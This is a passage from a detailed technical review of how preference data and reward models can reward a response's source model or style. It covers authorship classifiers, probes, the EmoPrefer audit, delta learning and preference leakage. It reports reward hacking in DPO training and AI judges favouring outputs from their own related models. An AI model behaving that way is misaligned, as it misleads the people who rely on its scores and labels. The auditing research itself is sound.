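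In Dolci Think DPO, the preferred response always comes from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen 3 0.6B. The most similar of these pairs is Qwen 3 32B and 8B, at 73.8%. The 0.6B model is presumably easier to recognise than the 8B model.

Related models vary widely in how similar their text is. Modarres and colleagues also tested distilled models, which are smaller "students" derived from a larger "teacher". The classifier told student from teacher 74.6% of the time for a Llama pair, 77.9% for a Gemma pair and 99.6% for a Mistral pair. In their finest-grained comparison, they fine-tuned a model on mathematics with LoRA, a method that adds a small update to the weights, and then increased the update's strength in steps from zero to full. Using word and letter counts, the classifier told the adapted Llama models from the original 60.2% of the time on average, but it told models at neighbouring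 steps apart only 51.5% of the time. For Qwen, the figures were 70.5% and 56.5%.

Fingerprints can also pass from one model to another. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of the same Qwen base model, one on Llama's responses and the other on Gemma's, and a classifier then told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. When they fine-tuned Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, classification accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. Something similar seems to have happened with released models. The three strongest detectors that Desai and colleagues tested attributed at least 89% of texts by Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, to Claude, and identified the same dry wit in both. Like model C in the earlier example, Kimi K3 could therefore score well with a reward model that favours Claude's style, even if that reward model was trained on none of Kimi K3's responses.

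### What weakens the signal

How accurately a classifier identifies a response's source depends heavily on the task. Modarres and colleagues trained their classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth that covered five tasks. Accuracy was 95.3% on arguments and advice and 84.7% on explanations, but only 35.9% on rewriting a given passage and 39.4% on combining supplied notes. The last two tasks fix most of the content, which leaves less room for responses from different models to differ. Accuracy also varied widely by source. On the combining task, the classifier correctly identified every response by Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 15% of those by GPT-4.1, so an auditor should report accuracy by source as well as by task.

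The source of a text is harder to identify when the text is short or has been rewritten, but accuracy stays above chance. A full paraphrase by GPT-4o mini lowered the eight-family accuracy from 81.4% to 71.9%. When Modarres and colleagues also removed the first and last words, formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy fell to 55.9%, still more than four times chance. With only 50 words of such text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%, and the end of a response revealed more about its source than the beginning or middle.

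Sun and colleagues argue that because fingerprints survive paraphrasing and translation, models must differ in meaning as well as in wording. That is plausible, since even one-paragraph summaries gave 58.1% accuracy. But a paraphrase can also keep the order of the points and the layout. Modarres and colleagues told their paraphraser to preserve the broad organisation of paragraphs and lists, which may partly explain the further drop when they removed the formatting. In either case, a rewrite meant to remove A's style may leave enough of A for a reward model to recognise, which is a problem for the rewriting experiments discussed later.

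### Why pairs reveal more than single responses

Most attribution studies show the classifier one response at a time. Reward training compares two responses to the same prompt, which makes authorship easier to detect because the prompt's shared effects cancel out.

In a similar test, Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' responses to a prompt and subtracted that average from each embedding. Accuracy at identifying the source from embeddings alone rose from 66.0% to 83.8%. For Qwen 3 8B and 32B, it rose from 69.1% to 86.0%. They treat the method as a diagnostic because someone trying to trace a stray text would not have the other models' responses to the same prompt. A preference dataset, however, always includes both responses being compared. With two responses, subtracting the average leaves half the difference between their embeddings, and the Bradley-Terry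 loss likewise depends only on the difference between two scores.

A classifier can identify the source more accurately from a pair of responses than from a single one, even when the two share no content that the comparison would cancel out. Suppose it scores each response for how much it resembles A's, and the scores for A and B follow bell curves of equal width. If it classifies 80% of single responses correctly, it will pick A's response out of a pair 88% of the time. An auditor of preference data should therefore report the accuracy on pairs too.

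### What a high score shows

A high classifier score shows that the text reveals its source, so a reward model that reads the same text could in principle learn to score responses by source. It doesn't show that the reward model does so. The classifier is trained on source labels, whereas the reward model is trained only on which response won, so its training encourages it to identify the source only if that helps predict the winner. On EmoPrefer, a preference dataset that the next section examines, a source classifier reaches 99.5% accuracy, but even that would be harmless if each source won half of its comparisons for reasons unrelated to its style.

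A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the classifier itself may be weak. Desai and colleagues found that, on the same texts, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer 59.9% of the time and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash only 11.1%. In experiments with public models by Suzuki and colleagues, accuracy kept rising as the training data grew to a million texts per model. An auditor who finds nothing with a bag-of-words classifier and 500 responses may therefore have missed differences that a stronger classifier or more data would reveal.

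Even if the classifier can accurately identify the source from the whole text, the auditor may still be able to adjust for a short list of quality measures. The auditor can test whether the sources overlap on those measures by running the classifier again on the measures alone.

### Inside the reward model

The same test works on a reward model's internal representations. As Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, set out, a typical reward model turns the prompt and response into a hidden state h, a long list of numbers, and computes the score as

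r = w · h + b,

where w is a list of fixed weights and b is a constant. The auditor records h for each response, usually at the last token, and trains a logistic regression to predict the source from it, with the same split by prompt. Researchers call such a classifier a probe. Running the probe on the underlying language model as well shows whether reward training made the source easier or harder to read.

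A successful probe does not show that the score depends on the source. If the numbers in h that encode the source have zero weight in w, a probe can identify the source every time even though the source has no effect on the score. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, describes this gap between what a probe finds and what the model uses as a main limitation.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposes removing the information and observing what changes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do this for reward models. They average the hidden states of responses with and without some attribute, take the difference between the averages, and scale it to length 1 to get a direction p. They then remove that direction from every hidden state:

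h′ = h − (p · h)p.

Each response's score changes by −(w · p)(p · h). If the average hidden states for sources A and B are 2 units apart along p and w · p is 0.25, the direction gives A a 0.5-point lead over B.

Applying the recipe directly to sources appears to correct the scores but can't show why they differ. The difference in average score between A and B is w · (mean h for A − mean h for B), and p points exactly along the difference in mean h. Removing p therefore brings the average gap to zero on those responses whatever caused it, even if A leads only because its answers are better.

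Fein and colleagues avoid the problem for length by comparing long and concise correct answers to the same questions. Finding a direction for source requires similar contrasts, such as rewrites or responses of matched quality, and the auditor should measure the direction's effect on fresh responses. Even then, one direction may not be enough, because Fein and colleagues class sensitivity to model style among the biases that resist this kind of correction, as it is entangled with content.

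A variant copies the information instead of deleting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes how researchers use a probe to identify part of the hidden state, then copy that part from one input into another. An auditor could copy this part from A's response into B's at a middle layer, run the remaining layers, and see whether B's score moves towards A's.

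The survey also notes that removal assumes a property can be taken out without changing anything else. If removing information about the source also removes information about quality, the test exaggerates the role of the source. The test can also miss a real effect. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) warns against concluding that a model ignores a feature because it still performs well after the feature is removed. The warning is based partly on experiments in which the removal targeted the label the model had to predict.

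### When the fingerprint is a matter of quality

Some of the features that reveal a text's source are unrelated to its quality. According to Desai and colleagues, the detectors recognised Claude partly by the spaces around its dashes and GPT by its curly quotation marks. Other revealing features clearly do affect quality. Gemini's news articles contained invented sources and quotations, GPT's pointed out gaps in the evidence, and Claude's op-eds were full of accurate detail. A reward model should penalise invented quotations, even though this will lower the scores of Gemini's articles.

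Suppose A's answers are correct 95% of the time and B's 60%, independently of each other, and two classifiers must each identify A's response in 1,000 pairs. The first ignores style, picking the correct response when only one is correct and guessing otherwise. The second recognises A's style 90% of the time, whether or not the answer is correct.

| Pairs | Number | Accuracy using correctness | Accuracy using style |
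|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 570 | 50% | 90% |
| Only A correct | 380 | 100% | 90% |
| Only B correct | 30 | 0% | 90% |
| Both wrong | 20 | 50% | 90% |
| All | 1,000 | 67.5% | 90% |

The first classifier scores well above chance even without a stylistic fingerprint, so the auditor should compare the text classifier with one given only the measured quality, not just with 50%. The auditor should next check the pairs in which both responses are correct, since correctness cannot help identify the source there. The 30 pairs in which only B is correct are few but especially useful, because the two cues predict opposite answers.

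*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) takes a similar approach to testing whether models recognise their own writing. A model could appear to recognise its writing by using quality as a rule of thumb, so the paper restricts some analyses to responses where judging quality should help less and examines what recognition remains.

If A were always correct and B always wrong, only the second row of the table would contain pairs, and positivity would fail. The auditor would then need some wrong answers from A or correct ones from B, obtained by sampling more responses or editing existing ones.

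Hedging, another trait by which the detectors recognised GPT, is harder to classify than correctness because it can reflect either quality or style. A warning that the evidence is thin improves an answer when that is true, but is a nuisance when the facts are settled. An auditor who counts all hedging as style will treat some good judgement as bias, so hedging has to be classified prompt by prompt.

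## Testing whether the source predicts the preference label

Once an auditor knows that the text reveals its source, the next step is to measure how well the source predicts the label. This requires only a few recorded facts about each pair, without a reward model or the text of the responses. A reward model could match the accuracy of these source-based predictions by recognising sources alone.

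### Building a content-blind probe

A content-blind probe is a simple model that predicts the label from facts such as length or source, without using the text. It resembles an older check on datasets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Researchers trained models on the second sentence alone, and the models' success exposed flaws in the data.

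The auditor records the source and length of both responses in every pair, sets ties aside and splits the pairs by prompt into five groups, or folds, as for the source classifier. A logistic regression then predicts the labels in each fold from the other four. The simplest source probe gives each source g one weight, β(g):

P(a preferred to b) = σ(β(source of a) − β(source of b)).

This is the Bradley-Terry model with one score per source instead of one per response. Adding the difference in length between the two responses as another term shows how much length helps predict the preference label after accounting for source.

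The win-rate prior is simpler still. It is the share of its comparisons that a source wins in the training data:

π(g) = comparisons that g won / comparisons in which g appeared.

For a new pair, the rule picks the response whose source has the higher π. The auditor has to calculate π using only the four folds that do not contain that pair. Otherwise, a source that appears once and wins gets a π of 100%, and the rule is credited with predicting a win that was used to calculate π.

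The prior does not account for the strength of each source's opponents. If source C won 80% of its comparisons against a very weak model, and source B won 55% against strong ones, the prior favours C over B, perhaps wrongly. The regression adjusts for opponent strength as long as a chain of comparisons connects the sources, so it is safer when the pairing was uneven.

If annotators chose the first response more often than the second, a rule that always picks the first will be right more than half the time, so the chance baseline is above 50%. To compare a probe with a trained judge, an auditor should run both on the same pairs and count the pairs that only one of them gets right, because overlapping confidence intervals do not show that two predictors are equally good.

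### The EmoPrefer audit

In *EmoPrefer*, Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to watch a short video and choose which of two machine-written descriptions better captured the person's emotional state. The first release of the dataset, V1, has 574 pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The second, V2, has 2,096 pairs, each labeled by one annotator, with descriptions from seven sources.

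A 2026 research competition used both releases as training data for predicting people's choices. The organisers (Lian, Jia and colleagues, 2026) conclude in *MER 2026* that a model needs to combine all the modalities to predict preferences accurately, because the best of six untrained baselines was Qwen2.5-Omni, which handles both video and audio. But Qwen2.5-Omni was right on only four more of the 379 test pairs than Qwen2.5-VL, which takes no audio (78.9% against 77.8%).

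In *Style over Substance* (July 2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues audited the benchmark. They dropped 471 ties from V2, leaving 1,625 pairs, and trained three kinds of predictor. The content-blind probes used the lengths of the two descriptions, their sources, or both. A text judge, a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, received the two descriptions. An audio-visual judge, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni of similar size, also received frames from the video and usually its sound. The judges never received the names of the sources.

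The table shows each predictor's score on all pairs and on two subsets. In the length-matched subset, the two descriptions in each pair differ in length by less than 15%. The last column covers the "counter-stereotypical" subset, the 552 pairs in which the annotator preferred the description from the source with the lower win-rate prior.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 length-matched pairs | 552 counter-stereotypical pairs |
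|---|---|---|---|
| Length probe | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Source probe | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Length and source probe | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Win-rate prior | 64.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Text judge | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Audio-visual judge (12 frames and sound) | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni without fine-tuning | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

The scores are weighted F1, which averages the F1 scores for the two positions, weighting each by how often that position held the preferred description. The preferred description was in one position in 1,000 pairs and in the other in 625. A rule that always picks the more common position would be right 61.5% of the time but have a weighted F1 of 46.9, so the scores are not accuracies and 50 is not exactly chance.

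A regression with 18 inputs, none taken from the wording or the video, scores within a point of two fine-tuned judges with billions of parameters. Most of its predictive power comes from the source, since length alone scores 56.1. The regression has a slight advantage because it receives the true source, which the judges have to infer from the text. But Yang and colleagues picked each judge's best checkpoint using the same held-out pairs they scored it on, which slightly favours the judges.

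The source is easy to infer, since the classifier in the previous section identified it with 99.5% accuracy. Inferring it is useful in every pair, because the two descriptions always come from different sources in both releases. The sources' win rates range from 32% to 79%, and the win-rate prior agrees with 1,073 of the 1,625 labels (66%). Length does not explain this ranking, because the source with the longest descriptions wins only 63% of the time.

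V1, which has two sources, is even more lopsided. A probe that uses only the source scores 79.7. The best of the 20 multimodal models that Lian and colleagues tested on V1, none trained on the labels, scored 67.2. A probe that uses only length also scores 79.7, and only one pair in V1 has descriptions of similar length. V1 therefore cannot be used to separate the effects of source and length, which is an instance of the positivity failure described earlier.

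Yang and colleagues ran two further tests on the probes. In one, they shuffled the sources among the pairs before fitting, which broke the link between source and label but kept the same combinations of sources in the data. The source probe's score fell from 65.5 to 47.3, about the score for always picking the more common position. In the other, they swapped the two sources in each test pair without refitting the probe that used both length and source. The probe changed its choice in 45% of pairs, compared with 32% when they swapped the lengths instead.

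These tests confirm that the probes work as intended, which matters because a coding error could also produce a high score. They provide little evidence about the annotators or the fine-tuned judges. A source probe's only input is the sources, so it must fail when the sources are random. Yang and colleagues likewise say that the swaps show what controls the probe, not how annotators formed their preferences.

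### What the video added

If people choose the more accurate description, a judge that can check the video should do better than one that reads only text. Yang and colleagues found no such advantage on the length-matched pairs. Only the text judge was right on 38 of them, and only the audio-visual judge was right on 37. Using 16 frames instead of 12 made no difference, nor did using 8 frames without sound. A version trained to write out its reasoning before choosing scored 58.9, while the same model answering directly scored 65.0.

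The test is too small to rule out a modest benefit. Exactly one judge is right on 75 of the 310 pairs, so the difference between the judges has to reach about 17 pairs, more than 5% of the total, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The text and audio-visual judges are also different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the video. Yang and colleagues acknowledge both limits. The probe demonstrates that a high score is possible without checking the video. The audit's evidence on whether the judges actually ignore the video comes mostly from the counter-stereotypical pairs.

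### What a slice of contradicting labels can show

On these 552 pairs, the fine-tuned judges score between 20 and 42, well below the 50 or so expected from random guessing. Yang and colleagues read this as a systematic bias towards the favoured source. They also report that the judges follow the prior on roughly 60% to 80% of these pairs. This is the same finding, because every label here contradicts the prior, so a judge is wrong exactly when it follows the prior. The text judge, for example, follows it 79.7% of the time and is therefore right 20.3% of the time.

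Choosing pairs by their labels can make the best possible predictor score worse than random guessing. Suppose that, for any two sources, annotators prefer the stronger one's response with probability 0.65, and nothing in the text or video helps predict the exceptions. The best possible predictor then always picks the stronger source. In 1,000 pairs, it is right about 650 times. The remaining pairs make up the counter-stereotypical slice, so it scores 0% there. A predictor that guesses at random scores about 50% on the slice, even though its overall accuracy is only about 50%, compared with 65% for the best predictor.

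Even the best possible predictor can therefore score zero on the slice, so a low score cannot by itself show that a judge is biased. In some of the slice's pairs, the weaker source did write the better description. In the rest, the annotator made a mistake, guessed or had unusual taste. A good judge should match the annotator's label only in the first kind of pair.

EmoPrefer's labels are noisy enough for this to matter. Excluding ties, two annotators of V1 agreed on 69.3% of pairs, which Lian and colleagues call the upper bound of human agreement. A model's ceiling may be higher, depending on how disagreement is spread across pairs. If annotators are all equally likely to give the majority's answer on every pair, 69.3% agreement implies that each gives it 81% of the time, so a model that always predicted it would match a single annotator at that rate. If annotators instead always agree on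 some pairs and answer the rest at random, the ceiling is 69.3%. The ceiling is probably between the two. V2 has only one annotator per pair, so if its labels are about as noisy as V1's, judges that score 66 or 67 may be near the ceiling or well short of it.

The competition's test set suggests similar noise. Three annotators judged each of its 1,000 pairs and reached a consensus on only 380, one of which was a tie. On those consensus pairs, the unmodified Qwen2.5-Omni has a weighted F1 of 78.7, against 64.3 on V2. Requiring consensus removes noisy labels but also keeps only the easy pairs, and either effect would raise the score.

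EmoPrefer's annotators evidently responded to something in the individual descriptions, however. All three annotators agreed on every pair in V1, and in 114 of the 563 pairs without a tie (20%), they preferred the description from the source that usually loses. If each choice were a weighted coin toss with the same odds for every pair and annotator, unanimous choices would go against the usual winner that often only if each annotator chose it 61% of the time. Two annotators would then agree on 53% of pairs, but the observed rate is 69%. Some V2 labels that go against the usual winner are therefore probably right as well.

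The judges seem to respond to more than the source. A judge that only recognised sources would follow the prior about equally often whether or not the label agreed with it. If weighted F1 is treated as roughly equal to accuracy, the text judge's overall score implies that it follows the prior on about 90% of the pairs where the label agrees and 80% where it disagrees. For the audio-visual judge, the figures are 87% and 73%. The length and source probe has a gap of only about 4 points. The judges' wider gaps suggest that they use some evidence about individual descriptions, and that this gain is offset because they recognise sources less reliably than the probe, which is given the source, so the same overall score can come from different information.

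This calculation can mislead because a judge may follow the prior more often when one source is much stronger, and the label usually agrees with the prior in those pairs too. An auditor with the individual predictions can remove the problem by comparing the two rates separately for each combination of sources. Having a second annotator judge the counter-stereotypical pairs would also help. If the 65/35 toss fully explained the labels, the second annotator would repeat the first one's choice only 35% of the time. Higher agreement means that more of the slice consists of real exceptions that a good judge should catch.

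### Win rates and real quality

A source may win 79% of its comparisons because it describes emotions more accurately. A prior that matches two-thirds of the labels would then fairly summarize which sources write better descriptions. Nobody has scored the EmoPrefer descriptions for accuracy independently of the preferences, so the audit cannot show how much of the prior reflects style.

Other evidence suggests that win rates reflect a good deal of real quality. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates how much people favour each of 105 models after adjusting for the judged accuracy and visible style of the responses. Ten more points on an index of benchmark scores are associated with an advantage of 0.12 on the logistic scale, enough to win 53% of comparisons against an otherwise identical response. In a simpler version of the analysis, adding the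 response characteristics to the regression cuts the link between benchmark scores and preference by about half. Capable models therefore seem to win partly because their answers are more accurate and better formatted. Because accuracy and formatting enter the regression in the same step, this part of the advantage can't be cleanly divided into quality and style. The paper also presents the benchmark figure as descriptive, not causal.

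Yang and colleagues also tested models without any fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-Omni agreed with the prior on 64% of the counter-stereotypical pairs and Qwen2.5-VL on 67%, though neither had trained on EmoPrefer's labels. Yang and colleagues infer that the models and annotators share a stylistic preference, but the models and annotators might equally share a correct view of which sources write better descriptions. The finding does show that a judge can favour particular sources without having learned to do so from the dataset.

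### A model with three heads

Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut from a reward model and see what was left. They adapted ODIN, a 2024 method that splits a reward model's output into a part for length and a part for quality. Their version has three heads, or separate output layers, on a shared language model, and the reward for a description d is the sum

r(d) = r_C(d) + r_L(d) + r_G(d),

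where r_C is meant to capture content, r_L length, and r_G the win-rate prior of the source. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward plus a decorrelation penalty,

|ρ(r_C, ℓ)| + |ρ(r_C, π)| − ρ(r_L, ℓ) − ρ(r_G, π),

where ρ is the correlation within a batch of training examples, ℓ the length of the description and π the prior of its source. The first two terms push the content head to be uncorrelated with length and prior. The last two reward the other heads for tracking them. A further penalty keeps the content head's weights at right angles to those of the other two. After training, only the content head scores new descriptions.

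The decorrelation penalty worked as intended. In the text version, the content head's correlations with length and prior fell below 0.1, and its predictions matched the prior on 48% of the counter-stereotypical pairs. But its weighted F1 on all pairs was 50.5, close to guessing, compared with 61.3 for a version trained without the penalty. The audio-visual content head scored 46.2 overall and 58.4 on the counter-stereotypical pairs. Yang and colleagues point out that the second figure doesn't indicate better predictions of quality, since the head's predictions matched the prior only 42% of the time and so tended to oppose it.

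The agreement among V1's annotators makes it doubtful that the labels contain almost nothing but source and length, and the experiment's result has other explanations. The penalty cannot distinguish a good source's style from its accuracy. If one source is right more often, a head that measured accuracy perfectly would correlate with the prior, and training would push that correlation towards zero. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that decorrelation may remove legitimate signs of quality.

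In principle, the content head could still learn which of a source's descriptions are better than its average. But each training run had only about 1,300 pairs with noisy labels, and the other two heads already explained the easiest part of them. Scoring each description separately was also a weaker design. Without decorrelation, it gave 61.3 for text and 58.2 for video, against 66.5 and 66.8 for the judges that compared two descriptions directly. The near-chance result shows that this model recovered no usable content signal from this much data. A larger dataset with several annotators per pair might produce a different result.

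### When the larger model's response is always chosen

In EmoPrefer, the source predicts the label about two-thirds of the time. Geng and colleagues always choose the larger model's response, so in their data the source predicts the label every time. They call this delta learning because a model can learn from the difference in quality between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. Curci and colleagues (October 2026) ask what else a model learns from such pairs.

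Take any feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list. Let p_c be the share of chosen responses that have it and p_r the share of rejected responses. Now predict the label from this feature alone: if only one response has the feature, pick that one, and if both or neither have it, toss a coin. Write P(1,0) for the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, P(0,1) for those in which only the rejected one does, and P(1,1) and P(0,0) for both and neither. The accuracy is

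P(1,0) + ½[P(1,1) + P(0,0)].

The four shares sum to 1, so the bracket equals 1 − P(1,0) − P(0,1), and the accuracy becomes ½ + ½[P(1,0) − P(0,1)]. Since p_c = P(1,0) + P(1,1) and p_r = P(0,1) + P(1,1), the difference in the new bracket is simply p_c − p_r. If the feature is commoner in rejected responses, the rule should pick the response that lacks it. In general, then,

accuracy = 1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2.

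If 80% of chosen and 30% of rejected responses contain a list, the accuracy is 0.5 + 0.5/2, or 0.75.

Curci and colleagues prove this assuming that the two models write their responses independently, but the steps above don't need that assumption. With independent responses, 56% of pairs have a list only in the chosen response, 6% only in the rejected one and 38% are ties, which gives 56 + 19 = 75%. If every prompt that draws a list from the smaller model also draws one from the larger, 50% of pairs have a list only in the chosen response and 50% are ties, which gives 50 + 25 = 75% again. An auditor can therefore apply the formula to real pairs, where the prompt often affects both responses, by counting how often the feature occurs in the chosen responses and in the rejected ones.

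The average over a whole dataset can hide a strong cue. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 90% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its essays, while the smaller model uses them in 30% of its mathematics answers and 90% of its essays. If the dataset is half mathematics and half essays, both models use lists 60% of the time, and guessing the source from the presence of a list is 50% accurate. Within each type of prompt, the accuracy is 80%. A reward model reads the prompt as well as the response, so it can learn to reward lists in mathematics answers and penalise them in essays. The auditor should calculate the accuracy separately for each type of prompt.

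### Why a pool of sources helps, and when it does not

Drawing responses from many models can weaken these cues. Curci and colleagues show that in pooled data the accuracy depends on the average of p_c − p_r over all pairings. If the chosen response comes from a model that uses lists often in some pairs and from one that rarely uses them in others, the differences partly cancel. They cancel completely if the labeler judges only quality and the feature is unrelated to quality across the pool.

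The second condition often fails. If stronger models tend to write longer answers, the chosen responses will be longer on average however many models are in the pool. Curci and colleagues note this exception and leave it for future work. It also limits how much pooling can reduce source confounding. If the labels are reasonably accurate, a feature that marks the sources that win most often is necessarily related to quality, so its differences do not cancel. EmoPrefer V2 pools seven sources, and the source still predicts 66% of its labels. Pooling makes any one habit less informative, but a reward model that can tell all the sources apart can still learn how often each one wins.

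The length measurements fit this account. Curci and colleagues started from a pooled dataset labeled by an AI judge, in which the chosen response was the longer one in 55% of pairs. When they replaced the responses with those of Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, the chosen response was longer in 82% of pairs, and with two Gemma 2 models it was longer in 87%. For two pairs of OLMo 2 models, it was longer in 48% and 44%, so using a single pair of models does not always create a length cue.

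One of those OLMo 2 pairs nevertheless differed recognisably in style. On grade-school mathematics problems, a logistic regression using 11 formatting features, such as bold text and the symbols around the final answer, separated chosen from rejected responses with an AUROC of 83%. This means it had an 83% probability of ranking a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one. The AUROC was 100% for another pair of models, picked to show how extreme the problem can become.

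Some of these features may not be purely stylistic. Several mark the final answer, and Curci and colleagues argue that a marker the task required would appear in both responses and so could not distinguish them. But a weaker model may omit a required marker more often, and a judge would be right to penalise that. The classifier shows that formatting identifies the source, which in this dataset is the label, but it does not show that every formatting difference is irrelevant.

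### Does the shortcut spoil training?

Curci and colleagues trained several models with DPO on the same prompts and varied the source of the responses. The table shows the change in average score over seven benchmarks, in percentage points. "Single pairs" is the average over five datasets, each built from the responses of one larger and one smaller model. "Nine sources" also uses no AI judge and draws its responses from nine models, ranked in three tiers by their benchmark scores.

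| Model trained | Original pool with AI judge | Single pairs | Nine sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Single pairs did worse than the original data for all four models, and also for OLMo 2 1B, the model the original dataset was designed for. OLMo 2 1B gained 4.80 points over four benchmarks from the original data and lost 0.14 on average from single pairs. But DPO's implicit reward model learned to tell chosen from rejected responses much more accurately on the single pairs, by about 27%. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the training measures improve while the model's abilities do not.

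Some of that difference in accuracy would arise without any stylistic shortcut, because labels that follow a fixed rule are easier to predict than the choices of an imperfect judge. The original data also differs from the single pairs in having both more sources and an AI judge. The comparison with nine sources removes the judge, and there the gains are smaller and uneven. Most of them come from an instruction-following test. Qwen1.5 4B gained 9.1 points on that test but lost about 3 points each on a mathematics test and a programming test.

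The nine-source dataset differs from the single pairs in which models it uses as well as how many. Another dataset, in the paper's appendix, gives a cleaner comparison because it mixes seven of the models used in the single pairs. Adding sources seems to help a little on its own. With this dataset, the average gain rose from 0.55 to 0.79 for Qwen2, from 0.82 to 1.21 for Gemma and from 0.14 to 0.49 for Mistral, but fell from 0.15 to 0.11 for Qwen1.5.

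The original delta learning results were far better. Geng and colleagues took the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model from before its preference training and trained it on pairs of responses from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. Its average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the full Tülu 3 preference data. With a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, data from a single pair of models gave 55.0 and the original multi-model data gave 54.8. When GPT-4o relabelled the Qwen pairs, it reversed about a fifth of the labels, so the source no longer perfectly predicted the label. Training on the relabelled pairs gave an average of 62.9, so the perfect link did no measurable harm in that experiment.

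Geng and colleagues also used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer responses with three bold section headings over responses with two. The model went from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1, turning nearly every word into a heading. When both responses had three headings, the number barely changed. DPO can therefore amplify a small but consistent difference in style far beyond anything in the data.

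Their other control is less informative about style. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B version, and its average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Reversing the labels lowered the average to 63.2, so the direction of the labels matters, but reversing them reverses the difference in style as well as the difference in quality.

No single factor explains why the two groups got such different results. They used different prompts, different pairs of source models and mostly different kinds of starting models. Geng and colleagues trained models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that had not yet had preference training. Most of the models that Curci and colleagues trained were finished chat models, but OLMo 2 1B was not, and it did badly too. Geng and colleagues also found that some single pairs made their model worse, namely Qwen 2.5 72B with the 32B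 or 14B version. When the source predicts the label perfectly, a model can learn a shortcut, but whether training suffers depends on conditions that nobody has yet isolated. A direct test would randomise one stylistic feature across chosen and rejected responses and leave the rest unchanged. Curci and colleagues considered this impractical on a large and varied dataset because the relevant features differ between types of prompt.

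### When the judge is related to a source

When an AI judge supplies the labels, a source can also win because its habits resemble the judge's. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied a version of this in which the judge never compares its own text. Preference leakage occurs when an AI judge favours models trained on its own output or a related model's.

They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned copies of two smaller base models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers, so each large model had two "students", one from each base model. The students answered the questions in two benchmarks, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three large models judged the students' answers in pairs.

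For students i and j, write w_i(k) for the share of comparisons that student i wins when judge k decides, with each judge named after its own student. Let m_i be the average of w_i(i) and w_i(j). The preference leakage score is

½ [ (w_i(i) − m_i)/m_i + (w_j(j) − m_j)/m_j ].

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins against Gemini's student, while Gemini gave GPT-4o's student only 36.8%. GPT-4o's figure is 9.15 points, or 19.9%, above the two judges' average of 45.95%. Gemini gave its own student 63.2% and GPT-4o gave it 44.9%, so Gemini's figure is 16.9% above their average of 54.05%. The leakage score is the mean of 19.9% and 16.9%, or 18.4%.

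| Judges and their students | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 28.7% | 18.4% | 37.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama and Gemini | 13.1% | 19.8% | 25.4% | 18.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | −1.5% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 2.3% |

The score measures how far two judges disagree in the direction of their own students. It cannot show which judge is biased, and it would be zero if both favoured the same student for bad reasons. All the high scores involve Gemini. When compared with the verdicts of three people on a sample of 100 AlpacaEval questions, Gemini seemed to favour its students most, followed by GPT-4o and then Llama. Preference leakage thus seems to vary between judges, so an auditor probably could not correct for it by subtracting a constant.

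The effect weakens as the judge becomes less closely related to the model that produced the student's training data. With GPT-4o and Gemini as judges and Mistral models as students, the average score over both benchmarks was 23.6%. It fell to 8.9% when the judges were the closely related GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and to 2.8% with older models from the two families. The score was also lower, at 5.2%, when the large models only labelled pairs of responses written by others and the students trained on those labels with DPO. Students therefore seem to pick up more of a judge's preferences from its text than from its labels.

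Hiding the names of the sources does not solve the problem, because judges can favour their own students' answers without recognising them. When asked to identify those answers, the judges did no better than chance, with accuracies from 30% to 53%. A small trained classifier correctly identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove particular features, this time with Gemini 2.0 as the judge. For the GPT-4o and Gemini students, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style and to 9.8% without the formatting, so familiar style and layout appear to account for a good part of the favouritism. The scores were lowest on mathematical questions and higher on writing and programming, where there is more room for taste.

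A content-blind probe cannot separate this favouritism from quality, because both raise the source's win rate. To look for it, the auditor can have an unrelated judge, or preferably people, relabel a sample of the pairs, and then recalculate each source's win rate. Suppose source A wins 70% of its comparisons under a judge from its own family and 60% under people who see the same pairs. Because the responses are the same, the 10-point gap comes from a difference in taste between the judge and the people. The 60% win rate may still partly reflect style, because people also have stylistic preferences.

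## Evidence that trained reward models favour particular sources

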